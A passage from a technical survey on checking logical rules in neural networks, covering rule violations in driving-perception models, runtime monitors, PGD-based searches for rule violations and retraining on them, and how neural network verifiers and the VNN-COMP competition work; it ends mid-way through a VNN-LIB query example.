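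Most of the rules (214) forbid two labels from applying to the same box. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, a 2024 follow-up, gives the example "A traffic light cannot turn left". Another 27 rules link one label to several others, such as "if something is crossing, it is a pedestrian or a cyclist". The last two require each box to contain at least one road user or traffic light, and everything except traffic lights to have a location. Together, the rules permit 4,985,868 of the roughly 2.2 trillion possible label combinations.

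Giunchiglia and colleagues kept only rules that every human-labelled box satisfies. They dropped "it is not possible to both move towards and move away" because some mislabelled boxes violated it. They also left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings", which real pedestrians often ignore.

The researchers trained six video models on the data without using the rules. Depending on the threshold for accepting a label, between 90% and 99% of the predictions broke at least one rule. All six models labelled some traffic lights as both red and green. More accurate models did not necessarily break fewer rules. RCGRU, the most accurate of the six at the looser standard for box position, broke rules more often than the least accurate, C2D.

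At high thresholds, many of the breaches behind the 90% figure are probably missing labels rather than contradictions such as "red and green". A prediction with no labels breaks exactly two rules, the ones that require a label, and the models broke about two rules per prediction on average. A model can't satisfy this set of rules vacuously, because reporting no labels always breaks those two rules.

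Giunchiglia and colleagues then corrected the outputs so that every prediction satisfied all 243 rules. Their first method changes as few labels as possible. Finding the smallest change is NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly, but a standard solver needed at most about a millisecond per prediction. The correction made all six models slightly less accurate. If a light is labeled "red" with a score of 0.9 and "green" with a score of 0.6, deleting either label fixes the contradiction, so this method may delete "red" even though its score is higher.

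A second method weights each label by the model's score and by how reliable the model is for that label. It removed every breach without reducing accuracy, but the largest gain was only 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 100, from 29.64 to 29.82. A prediction that obeys the rules can still be wrong, for example if the correction deletes "green" when the light was green.

Training with the rules raised accuracy by up to 1.4 points at the looser box standard, but did not significantly reduce the number of predictions that broke a rule. Developers who train with rules therefore still need to check whether the network obeys them.

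Recent vision-language models also give contradictory answers. *Seeking in Space* (2026) tests 17 models on pairs of questions with linked answers. One pair swaps the observer's position with the object the observer faces, so the correct answers are mirror images. Proprietary models broke this rule in 10% to 37% of cases when they could explore the scene, and some smaller models broke it about 75% of the time, the rate expected from random guessing. Proprietary and larger open models almost never gave inconsistent distance estimates, but consistent estimates can still be wrong.

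### Body parts at different distances

In *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, Schwalbe (2021) tested whether networks represent a pedestrian's leg the same way when it is farther away and fills fewer pixels. The networks were Mask R-CNN and two older image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG16.

Schwalbe estimated each person's height in the picture from the distances between labelled joints and sorted people into "far", "middle" and "close". For each body part, Schwalbe then trained one concept model on people of all sizes and others on a single size each, and compared their weight vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

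In the best layers, the single-size vectors had a similarity above 0.7 to the all-size vector, and the "far" vector differed most. Concept models trained on one size sometimes did worse on that size than the model trained on all sizes. Schwalbe concluded that the networks' representations of body parts are "mostly size invariant".

That conclusion is reasonable for the people in the test, but a similarity of 0.7 still allows an angle of about 45 degrees. More importantly, the method could estimate a size for only about 46% of the labelled people. It left out crowds and very small figures because they have no labelled joints, and small figures include distant pedestrians, one of the cases where a driver would most want assurance.

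The result also contrasts with the separate clusters that Mikriukov and colleagues later found for near and distant cars. Both findings could be true, because the earlier result concerns body parts and theirs concerns whole objects, and they trained a separate vector for every image. An engineer should therefore test each concept at the distances the rule has to cover.

### Rule monitors in use

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) classify consistency checks as one of four ways to spot errors from a model's own activations or outputs. Existing checks flag bounding boxes with implausible positions or proportions, and objects that flicker in and out of a video. Dario and colleagues note that these checks need expert knowledge and rarely transfer between applications.

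Logical rules can also correct a detector while it runs. Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, tried this in the driving simulator CARLA. Under one rule, the system infers that the light facing the car is red when a group of vehicles is crossing the car's path. Under another, it infers a hidden obstacle when several vehicles change lanes at the same place with no junction nearby. If a rule contradicts the detector's output, the system follows the rule.

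The network alone was only 24% to 76% accurate on traffic lights across eight recordings. Keeping the rules always active raised accuracy by 5 to 56 percentage points. The combined system was 100% accurate on stopped vehicles blocking the road. But every frame in those recordings had an obstruction, so an alarm that always fires would also have scored 100%.

Kimbrell and colleagues also tested a version that consults the rules only when the network is uncertain. The share of frames with a red light follows from the reported accuracy A, precision P and recall R:

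share = (1 − A) / (1 + R/P − 2R)

A system that always answered "red" would have been right about 89% of the time on the Town 2 recording and 98% on the Town 5 recording, more often than the combined system, which reached 83% and 94%. The combined system beat that baseline in Towns 1 and 3. The test with animals on the road is more convincing, because few frames contained one. The network alone found none of the animals, while the combined system found 29% in one town and 33% in another, without false alarms.

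Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, compared a random alarm with monitors that learn to predict a detector's mistakes from conditions such as weather, time of day and image contrast. The random alarm caught errors on 20% of the images and rejected good outputs on 24%. Two standard classifiers did no better at catching errors. The researchers' own monitor, built from fuzzy rules, rejected good outputs on only 1.4% of images but caught errors on only 1.8%. It caught none of the misses that could cause a collision with a stopped car.

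Other monitors avoid training a classifier for each concept. Kapoor and colleagues define a condition such as "object not grasped" by reference pictures, and treat it as true while the encoder's representation of the current image stays close to its representations of those pictures. In one example, the limit is a distance of 0.409. As a robot grasps the object, the distance rises from 0.327 to 0.427 over four frames, so the rule "never grasped" fails on the fourth. In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) predict from images how far each basic condition is from failing. Engineers can then combine these conditions into new rules without retraining, and a single calibration provides statistical guarantees for all of them. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case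 Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2025) compare a classifier's map of concepts for a new image with maps from its past correct and incorrect answers.

Consistency can also mean agreement between several models. *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models* (2025) uses logic to decide which models' detections to accept in an unfamiliar environment. Its successor, *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (2026), judges consistency by a single rule, that one object cannot belong to two classes, which was kept simple so that the method would work in new settings. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a vehicle monitor that compares the objects reported by different models inside a safety zone, whose size depends on speed, steering angle and braking distance. The vehicle uses the outputs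 that the majority of models support, so it will accept the error if most of them miss the same pedestrian.

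## Searching for rule violations and retraining on them

A monitor can detect a violation only when the camera delivers an image that breaks the rule. Falsification lets developers search for such images themselves, usually by slightly changing the pixels of a real photograph until the rule fails. They can then train the network on the images they find.

### Following the gradient of a rule

Take the rule "if it is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign", and let r, o and s be the values for "red", "octagonal" and "stop sign". In Gödel logic with the strong implication, the rule's score is

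F = max(1 − min(r, o), s)

For a clear photograph with r = 0.9, o = 0.8 and s = 0.95, F is 0.95. The network, the concept models and the fuzzy connectives are differentiable almost everywhere, so the software that computes gradients during training can also compute the gradient of F with respect to each pixel. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard adversarial attack, uses these gradients as follows.

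1. Start at the photograph x₀, or at a random point close to it.
2. Compute the gradient of F with respect to every pixel.
3. Move each pixel a small step η in the direction that lowers F.
4. Move any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value back to that limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, or until the rule is false.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to x ← Π(x − η · sign(∇F(x))), where Π is the projection.

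In the example, the first steps only lower s, because F depends on s alone until s falls below 0.2. The other term is then larger, so the next steps raise the lower of the two concept values. In product logic, the score is 1 − r·o·(1 − s), so every step depends on all three values. In Łukasiewicz logic, F is exactly 1 for this photograph and stays at 1 when any input changes slightly, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* describes the same problem for the residuated implications, whose gradients vanish whenever the right side is at least as true as the left.

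The rule can break because either the network or a concept model is wrong. If the photograph shows a stop sign, the network may no longer report one while the concept models still report red and octagonal. If the photograph shows something else, such as a grey octagonal sign, the concept model may wrongly report red while the network correctly reports no stop sign.

### Concept-based property attacks

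Dankworth and colleagues define a **concept-based property attack** as the search for the smallest change to an image that makes a rule over concepts and classes false. PGD only approximates this, since it looks for a violation within a fixed limit ε instead of minimising the change.

Any such rule can be rewritten as one or more implications α → β, with concepts on the left and classes on the right. Ordinary attacks are the special case where α is "true", meaning there is no concept condition. The rule "true → stop sign" is false whenever the network outputs any other class, so breaking it is an untargeted attack on a stop sign. Breaking "true → not speed limit 50" is a targeted attack, an attempt to make the network output one particular wrong class.

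Adding a concept condition can only shrink the set of violating outputs:

- "true → stop sign" is false when the network does not report a stop sign.
- "red and octagonal → stop sign" is false when the network does not report a stop sign and the concept models report red and octagonal.

Three yes-or-no outputs have eight possible combinations. Four break the first rule, and only one breaks the second. A network that correctly answers "stop sign" for every image within ε of a photograph therefore also satisfies the second rule for those images.

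Dankworth and colleagues' phrase "reduced search space" may overstate the result. They state their theorem for the class outputs alone, where the two sets are equal, because any answer other than "stop sign" becomes a violation when combined with "red" and "octagonal". The space shrinks only when we count classes and concepts together. PGD still searches the same pixels, and a smaller target can be harder to hit. An ordinary attack may succeed by making the sign look less red, which leaves the rule vacuously satisfied. Finally, although adding a condition to a rule removes violations, adding another rule to the list creates new ones, since breaking any one of them is enough.

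The approach is most useful for rules that ordinary attacks do not test, such as "if it is not octagonal, it is not a stop sign". An attack on this rule can produce an image that the network still classifies as a stop sign, although the concept model no longer detects an octagon. The same image would count as a failure in an attack meant only to change the class.

Minervini and Riedel (2018) had earlier searched for violations of logical rules in language models that decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it (*Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*). One of their rules was that if sentence A contradicts sentence B, then B contradicts A. They edited sentences to maximise the violation and used a separate language model to reject implausible text. Because the rules refer only to the model's own outputs, they needed no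 concept models, and every violation meant that at least one answer was wrong. Retraining on the violations improved accuracy on adversarial test sets by up to a relative 79.6%, but did not always improve it on ordinary ones.

### Retraining on violations

Dankworth and colleagues tested their attack on MNIST (handwritten digits) and GTSRB (photographs of German traffic signs). They also made a biased version of GTSRB by adding a 5-by-5-pixel square at the left edge of each image, in a colour unique to the sign's class, so a network can learn to classify the image from the square instead of the sign.

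They trained four CNNs (LeNet-5, M3, ResNet-8 and VGG-16) and a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They retrained each network on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, keeping the concept models fixed. As a control, they reversed the attack so that it changed images to make the rules more true. The table gives F1 scores on the original data for networks first trained on the biased set, with the standard deviation between runs.

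| Network | Before retraining | PGD on the class | Attack on the rules | Reversed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.522 ± 0.053 | 0.965 ± 0.007 | 0.965 ± 0.005 | 0.964 ± 0.004 |
| M3 | 0.989 ± 0.002 | 0.989 ± 0.001 | 0.989 ± 0.004 | 0.989 ± 0.002 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.296 ± 0.035 | 0.861 ± 0.050 | 0.881 ± 0.041 | 0.862 ± 0.050 |
| VGG-16 | 0.689 ± 0.002 | 0.988 ± 0.010 | 0.993 ± 0.002 | 0.991 ± 0.003 |
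| ViT | 0.132 ± 0.025 | 0.926 ± 0.008 | 0.939 ± 0.007 | 0.925 ± 0.011 |

Dankworth and colleagues conclude that attacking the rules removes the bias better than ordinary PGD does, but their evidence is weak. On ResNet-8, the rule attack's advantage of 0.020 is less than half of either method's standard deviation. If each method had five independent runs, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.029, so the advantage could easily be due to chance. ResNet-8 also gained 0.020 over PGD on the unbiased traffic signs, which suggests that the advantage has little to do with the bias. The advantage of 0.013 on ViT is more convincing, at nearly three standard errors, but ViT is the only network in the table that is not a CNN.

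All three kinds of retraining produced gains much larger than the differences between them. The paper does not report results for retraining on clean images alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the attacks.

On images attacked with PGD, ordinary PGD retraining worked better than retraining on rule violations for M3 and ViT, while the two methods did about equally well for ResNet-8 and VGG-16. On the unbiased traffic signs, M3's F1 was 0.935 after PGD retraining and 0.788 after retraining on rule violations. For ViT the scores were 0.866 and 0.689. Retraining on rule violations still helped M3 considerably, since it scored only 0.114 without any retraining. But retraining with the reversed attack raised M3's score more, to 0.849, so much of this robustness probably comes from training on perturbed images of any kind.

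Some VGG-16 runs on MNIST failed to converge. After retraining on rule violations, the mean F1 was 0.913, with a standard deviation of 0.253. The paper reports five runs, but five scores between 0 and 1 with that mean cannot vary so much. The figures would fit fifteen runs with one ending near zero. The figures for the reversed attack would fit fifteen runs with two failures. PGD retraining had no such failures.

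### Problems with the rules and the size of the changes

Some of the rules are also a problem. As printed, the rule for "no entry" requires a network to report that class exactly when a sign is circular and white with a red border. A speed-limit sign also fits this description, so even a perfect network with perfect concept models would break the rule on every speed-limit sign. Under one digit rule, an eight contains a crossing, but under another, anything with a crossing is a four or a seven, so no network can predict "eight" without breaking one of them. An earlier version of the definition by Dankworth and colleagues required the rule to hold on the original image, which would exclude such cases.

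The attacks also allowed large changes. Dankworth and colleagues chose ε = 0.3 on MNIST and used it throughout. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, this can turn a greyish pixel with red, green and blue values of (0.5, 0.4, 0.4) into a strong red of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). If an attack recolours a grey sign this way, red is the correct output for the concept model. With changes this large, attacking a rule may also differ little from attacking the class. On GTSRB, at least 99% of the images that the rule attack produced for ResNet-8, VGG-16 and ViT were also misclassified.

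Retraining on rule violations did not clearly make networks follow the rules better than ordinary PGD retraining did. On traffic signs attacked through the rules, LeNet-5 satisfied 21% of the rules before retraining and 84% after either kind. ViT went from 27% to 65% with PGD retraining, but only to 56% with retraining on rule violations.

Even the high percentages should be compared with a baseline. Each of the eight traffic-sign rules requires the network to report a class exactly when the concept models report certain concepts. If the concept models detected nothing, only the rule for the predicted class could fail, so compliance would be at least 7/8, or 87.5%. VGG-16 reached 96% after retraining, when its concept models for symbols had almost stopped working. Dankworth and colleagues had anticipated this kind of damage and suggested freezing the early layers, or retraining the concept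 models together with the network.

### Putting a missing rule into the training objective

In these experiments the rules determine which images enter the training set, while the class labels remain the target. Developers can also make the rule part of the target. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to AI Alignment*, do this with Logic Tensor Networks, a framework for training networks on rules scored in fuzzy logic. A user first queries a trained network through concept models, then adds any missing rule and continues training. If K is the list of rules and θ the network's weights, training looks for

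θ* = argmax Sat(K, θ)

where Sat combines the truth values of all the rules into one score. The gradient now changes the weights to make the rules truer, whereas in an attack it changes the pixels to make them falser.

Their example uses GoogLeNet, a CNN trained on the ImageNet photograph collection. They trained concept models for "stripes" and for "equid" (a member of the horse family), among others, with 150 positive images per concept. The query "every striped equid is a zebra" had a truth value of 0.98 over 3,000 images. The network also classified a quagga, an extinct animal with brown stripes, as a zebra. To change this, they added the rule

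equid(x) ∧ stripe(x) ∧ ¬blackAndWhite(x) → ¬zebra(x)

Five further training iterations raised the rule's truth value from 0.09 to 0.94 and reduced the quagga's zebra score to 0.08. Training could also have satisfied the rule by making the concept models stop detecting stripes, but the truth value of "striped equid" for the quagga was still 0.97.

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez report the effect on only one quagga picture and do not say whether the network still recognised ordinary zebras and the other ImageNet classes as well as before. Zoologists regard the quagga as a subspecies of the plains zebra, so the network's original answer was defensible. The method makes a network follow whatever rule the user writes, even if the rule is wrong.

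Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, combine this idea with a search. For each training example, PGD looks for the nearby input that violates the rule most, and training then changes the weights to reduce the violation there. The total loss is

λ × prediction loss + (1 − λ) × worst rule violation found

The rule for MNIST was that no output may change by more than 0.05 when pixels change by up to 0.3. Training with this rule raised the share of test images on which PGD found no violation from 0.5% to about 92%. Accuracy fell from 99.3% to 97.0% with DL2, a logic designed for training, and to 86.3% with fuzzy logic.

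Cordeiro and colleagues describe turning a specification into a loss as the weakest form of training a network to satisfy a property. Certified training offers stronger guarantees but usually supports fewer kinds of property.

### When the search finds nothing

A failed search is stronger evidence that a network obeys a rule when the search is better at finding violations. When Flinkow and colleagues tested their ordinary MNIST network with one random change per image, the requirement held on 86% of images, but with PGD it held on only 0.5%. Testing only random changes would have made the network seem fairly stable.

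PGD can be just as misleading. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* compares an improved version of PGD with the verifier Marabou on networks trained with different logics. The paper's own logic, QLL, is designed so that gradients do not vanish. One requirement is that small changes to a digit do not change its class. Another is that a network shown a die reports exactly one of each pair of opposite faces.

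| Requirement and training logic | PGD found no violation | Marabou proved the requirement | Undecided after 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit class, Gödel | 94.7% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Digit class, QLL | 67.7% | 46.0% | 30.0% |
| Die faces, Łukasiewicz | 92.2% | 5.9% | 8.1% |
| Die faces, QLL | 51.5% | 14.7% | 5.9% |

Marabou ran on a random subset of the test images, so the columns do not cover exactly the same cases. In the first row, PGD found no violation for about 95% of the digits, but Marabou found one for nearly all the digits it examined. The vanishing gradient is a likely reason, because once an image satisfies a fuzzy rule, the rule's score may no longer indicate where a violation lies.

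Marabou could not prove the requirement for any image on the networks in the first row, even though these networks look safer than those in the second row under PGD alone. Training against a particular search can therefore make violations harder for that search to find without removing them.

The share of images for which the search finds no violation is an upper limit on the share for which the rule holds throughout the scope. Engineers can tighten this limit by starting the search from more random points and by guiding it with the score of a logic whose gradient does not vanish.

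## How neural network verifiers work, and what limits them

PGD tests one image at a time, so it can miss a violation in an image it doesn't test. A verifier analyzes a whole range of inputs together.

The main obstacle to verification is the ReLU. When its input z is at least 0, it is active and outputs z. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. Nearly everything else in a simple CNN is linear, because a convolution only multiplies by fixed weights and adds. Many CNNs also use max pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring activations. Max pooling can be written with ReLUs, since max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. Bollig uses this identity to build a small network that computes the maximum.

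### A rule small enough to check by hand

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two ReLUs:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x)

Let c = h₁ − 0.5 be the score for a concept and s = h₁ − h₂ the score for a class. The rule is

c > 0 → s > 0

The rule is true. The difference h₁ − h₂ always equals x, and c is above 0 only when x is above 0.5.

The simplest form of **bound propagation** computes an interval for each number in turn:

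1. Since x lies in [−1, 1], both h₁ and h₂ lie in [0, 1].
2. A counterexample needs c > 0, so h₁ must be above 0.5.
3. Since h₂ is at most 1, s is above 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.

This bound is correct but does not show whether the rule holds, because it allows s to be negative. The intervals allow h₁ = 0.6 together with h₂ = 1, although the first value requires x = 0.6 and the second requires x = −1. This happens because the intervals give the range of each number separately and do not capture that both depend on the same x.

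**Exact solving** splits each ReLU into its two linear cases. Here the sign of x decides both ReLUs:

- If x ≥ 0, then h₁ = x and h₂ = 0, so c = x − 0.5 and s = x. Whenever c > 0, s is above 0.5.
- If x < 0, then h₁ = 0 and c = −0.5. The concept is absent, so the rule holds vacuously.

The two cases cover every input, so the rule is proved.

Better bounds can sometimes avoid the split. On [−1, 1], ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. If h₁ > 0.5, the first bound gives x > 0. The second then gives h₂ < 0.5, so s > 0 and the rule follows. The bounds are barely tight enough here. With c = h₁ − 0.3, the rule is still true, but the same bounds give only s > −0.4, so the verifier has to split.

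### Combining bounds with splitting

A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units. Within one combination the network is linear, so checking for a counterexample means solving a system of linear inequalities, which computers do quickly. The difficulty is the number of combinations. Each network in ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, has only 300 ReLUs but up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

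Most modern verifiers therefore combine the two techniques in branch-and-bound. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes this method as a search tree. The verifier first computes bounds for the full scope. If the bounds rule out a counterexample, the proof is complete. If not, the verifier picks an undecided ReLU, creates one branch where it is active and one where it is inactive, and computes tighter bounds in each. It drops a branch once the bounds rule out a counterexample there, and stops the search if it finds a real counterexample.

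Bounds also reduce the number of splits. If they show that a ReLU's input is positive throughout the scope, that ReLU is always active and doesn't need a split. Many ReLUs are fixed in this way when the scope is a set of small changes to one photograph, but far fewer would be for a scope such as "all street images".

Elsaleh and colleagues save further work by recording combinations of ReLU states that the verifier has already ruled out. These combinations stay impossible if the next query covers a smaller scope or a smaller set of forbidden outputs. Reusing them made Marabou up to 1.9 times faster on tasks such as finding the largest safe change to an image. The same method would suit a search for the largest scope over which a rule holds.

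Other verifiers keep track of how numbers depend on each other by using richer shapes than intervals. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, uses star sets:

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, where Pα ≤ q

Here c is the centre (not the concept score), each v is a direction, and the inequalities limit how far the set extends along those directions. In the small example, the inputs to the two ReLUs form a star set with centre (0, 0) and the single direction (1, −1), so every point in the set has the form (x, −x). A linear layer maps a star set exactly to another star set. At a ReLU, NNV either splits the set, which is exact, or encloses the result in one larger set, which is faster.

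*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, September 2026) compares these options with interval bounds from a MathWorks library. The table gives the results for 20 instances of ACAS Xu's "clear of conflict" rule.

| Method | Proved | Violated | Undecided | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 0 | 3 | 17 | 0.06 seconds |
| Star sets, approximate | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0.69 seconds |
| Star sets, exact | 8 | 3 | 9, all timeouts | 58 seconds |

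Interval bounds proved nothing, as in the small example. Exact analysis would settle every instance given enough time, but with a 15-minute limit it proved fewer than the approximate version. The average time for exact analysis evidently excludes timeouts, since nine 15-minute runs alone would push it above 400 seconds.

### Why the worst case is hard

Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proves that it is co-NP-complete to decide whether a rule "if φ(x), then ψ(f(x))" holds for every input x of a ReLU network f, where φ and ψ are combinations of linear inequalities. The rule in the small example has this form, with "x is between −1 and 1" as φ and "c ≤ 0 or s > 0" as ψ.

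A yes-or-no problem is in co-NP if every "no" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. When a network breaks a rule, the certificate lists which ReLUs are active and which of the rule's inequalities are true at the counterexample. With this list fixed, all the constraints are linear, so a computer can quickly check whether some input satisfies them.

"Complete" means that the problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in co-NP. Wurm shows this with a reduction from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a formula such as

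(a or b or not d) and (not a or b or d) and …

Each bracket is a clause with three literals, where a literal is a variable or its negation. The reduction turns any such formula into a network and a rule:

1. Give the network one input xᵢ in [0, 1] for each variable.
2. Build a function f that cuts numbers off at 0 and 1. Three ReLUs suffice: f(t) = ReLU(ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1)).
3. For each variable, compute f(2xᵢ − 1) for "true" and f(1 − 2xᵢ) for "false". At most one of the two is above 0.
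4. For each clause, add up the values of its three literals and apply f. The result is 1 only if the sum is at least 1, so at least one literal must be above 0.
5. If there are q clauses, output ReLU(sum of the clause values − (q − 1)). This equals 1 only if every clause value is 1.

The rule is "if all inputs are in [0, 1], the output is below 1". A satisfying assignment breaks the rule, because entering it as zeros and ones makes the output 1. Any input that breaks the rule also gives a satisfying assignment, found by setting each variable to true or false according to which of its two values is above 0, or to either one if neither is. The rule therefore holds exactly when the formula has no solution. The network needs only a few ReLUs per variable and clause, so a fast method for checking every rule would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

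The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that 3-SAT needs exponential time. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026. The refutation removes the support for lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis, but co-NP-completeness does not depend on it.

Unless P = NP, no algorithm can check every rule on every ReLU network in time polynomial in the size of the problem. This worst-case limit is a poor guide to how hard a particular trained network is to check, because training does not normally produce a network that encodes a hard logic formula, and limiting the check to a small range of inputs can fix most of the ReLUs as active or inactive. The number of weights is also a poor guide, since a small network that encodes a hard formula may take longer to check than a large one checked only around a single image.

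Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. The tool ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but fewer ReLUs are fixed, which makes the same property harder to prove. Finding out how long a proof will take therefore largely requires running the verifier.

Wurm also shows that deciding whether a list of rules contradicts itself is co-NP-hard when the rules use general linear inequalities. The contradictions in the digit rules from Dankworth and colleagues' experiments were easy to spot by reading the rules, but contradictions in a long list of numerical rules may not be.

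### Results from the verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing for leaving the instance undecided, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools, with α,β-CROWN first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. α,β-CROWN combines branch-and-bound with straight-line bounds like those in the small example, and runs on graphics processors. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it won again in 2026, when 13 tools took part. It settled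 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came a close second with 3,108. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

The 2026 competition results also show how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, runs PGD and then tries straight-line bounds without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, or 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, or 27% as many. Part of the gap arises because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and took part in fewer benchmarks. Still, the basic methods seem much more effective at finding violations than at proving that there are none.

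On ACAS Xu, three tools settled all 186 instances within a limit of about two minutes per instance. Image networks are harder to verify. The table lists some of the image benchmarks from 2026. A change of 1/255 is one brightness level on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

| Benchmark | Network | What may vary |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million parameters, 150,528 input numbers | From one pixel to all pixels |
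| Certified training | CNNs for small photographs | Every pixel, by up to 1/255, 2/255 or 8/255 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | Every pixel, by up to 1/255 |
| YOLO | Simplified object detector, images of 52 by 52 pixels | Every pixel, by a small amount |
| MetaRoom | CNNs with 0.5 to 7.4 million parameters | Camera position, by as little as 0.01 millimetres |

VGG-16 is by far the largest of these, but its benchmark has only 18 instances, some of which change very few pixels. On two CNNs with 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters that sort photographs into 100 classes, α,β-CROWN settled 80% of 200 instances, with a limit of 100 seconds each. The α,β-CROWN team proposed this benchmark and had removed images that simple bounds could verify, so the rate on ordinary images would probably be higher.

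Most of these benchmarks test local robustness. The YOLO property comes closest to a rule about missed pedestrians, because it requires at least one box to keep detecting the same object under any pixel changes within the limit. Adding a linear concept model to a network adds few calculations, so the robustness results give a rough idea of how well a verifier could check a concept rule on images close to one photograph. But the benchmarks allow only tiny changes. Dankworth and colleagues used a limit of 0.3 in their attacks, or about 76/255, which is more than nine times the largest limit in the certified-training benchmark.

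Even at these small limits, networks that verifiers can handle well tend to be less accurate. The certified-training benchmark uses CNNs whose training was designed to make robustness provable. Before the competition, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network:

| Data, network and limit | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard width, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
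| CIFAR-10, wide, 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, standard width, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, standard width, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so 57.2% is a poor result for a modern CNN. Widening the first network made it slightly more accurate but lowered the share of proved images by almost six percentage points. The share of undecided images rose by almost eight points, which could account for the whole drop. The wider network may be just as robust but harder to verify.

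When a network is too large for a proof, NNV3 offers a probabilistic mode. It runs the network on random inputs from the scope and uses the outputs to build a set. With 99.9% confidence, this set contains the outputs of at least 99.9% of new inputs drawn in the same way. Tumlin and colleagues used it to check three properties of a small YOLO detector in about two minutes each. The guarantee depends on how the inputs are drawn, and the set can miss the output of a rare input that breaks the rule, so the method is a form of statistical testing rather than proof.

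### Rounding errors and wrong answers

Most verifiers ignore rounding, even though it can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the format cannot represent 100,000,001. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. Two programs that run the same network can therefore get slightly different scores if they add numbers in different orders.

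This matters when a score is close to the boundary in a rule. An engineer can guard against it by proving a slightly stronger rule. If rounding never moves c or s by more than 0.001, a proof of

c > −0.001 → s > 0.001

also covers the rounded program. Whenever the program computes a c above 0, the exact c is above −0.001, so the exact s is above 0.001 and the computed s is above 0. The engineer still needs a reliable limit on the rounding error, and a verifier whose own calculations are sound. PyRAT's developers say that it accounts for rounding when it runs on a CPU.

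Rounding also makes it harder to judge the competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions if they were within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the input must meet its conditions exactly, and the organisers run it through one fixed version of the software. If the output misses its condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool gets its points, but the result does not count as evidence against a tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that these rules make borderline cases reproducible but do not give them one true answer.

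Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs. In 2026, NeuralSAT had 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, nnenum had 58, and α,β-CROWN had one. Agate, a newcomer, had 955, which its developer attributes mainly to a late bug in the code that writes counterexamples. The organisers recorded no such results for Vibecheck, PyRAT or NNV.

These counts probably miss some false proofs. A false counterexample is easy to detect, but a wrong claim that a rule holds is discovered only if someone finds a real counterexample or already knows the answer. Two benchmarks address this problem. One consists of networks built from 100 random 3-SAT formulas with known answers, much as in Wurm's reduction. The other contains counterexamples placed where PGD is unlikely to find them. The organisers eventually want to require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

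### Writing a rule as a query

A verifier needs the network and the rule in a form it can read. The competition uses ONNX, a common file format for networks, and VNN-LIB for properties. A VNN-LIB query describes a counterexample, so the engineer has to negate the rule first. For the small example, the main part of a query in version 2.0 would be

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1])
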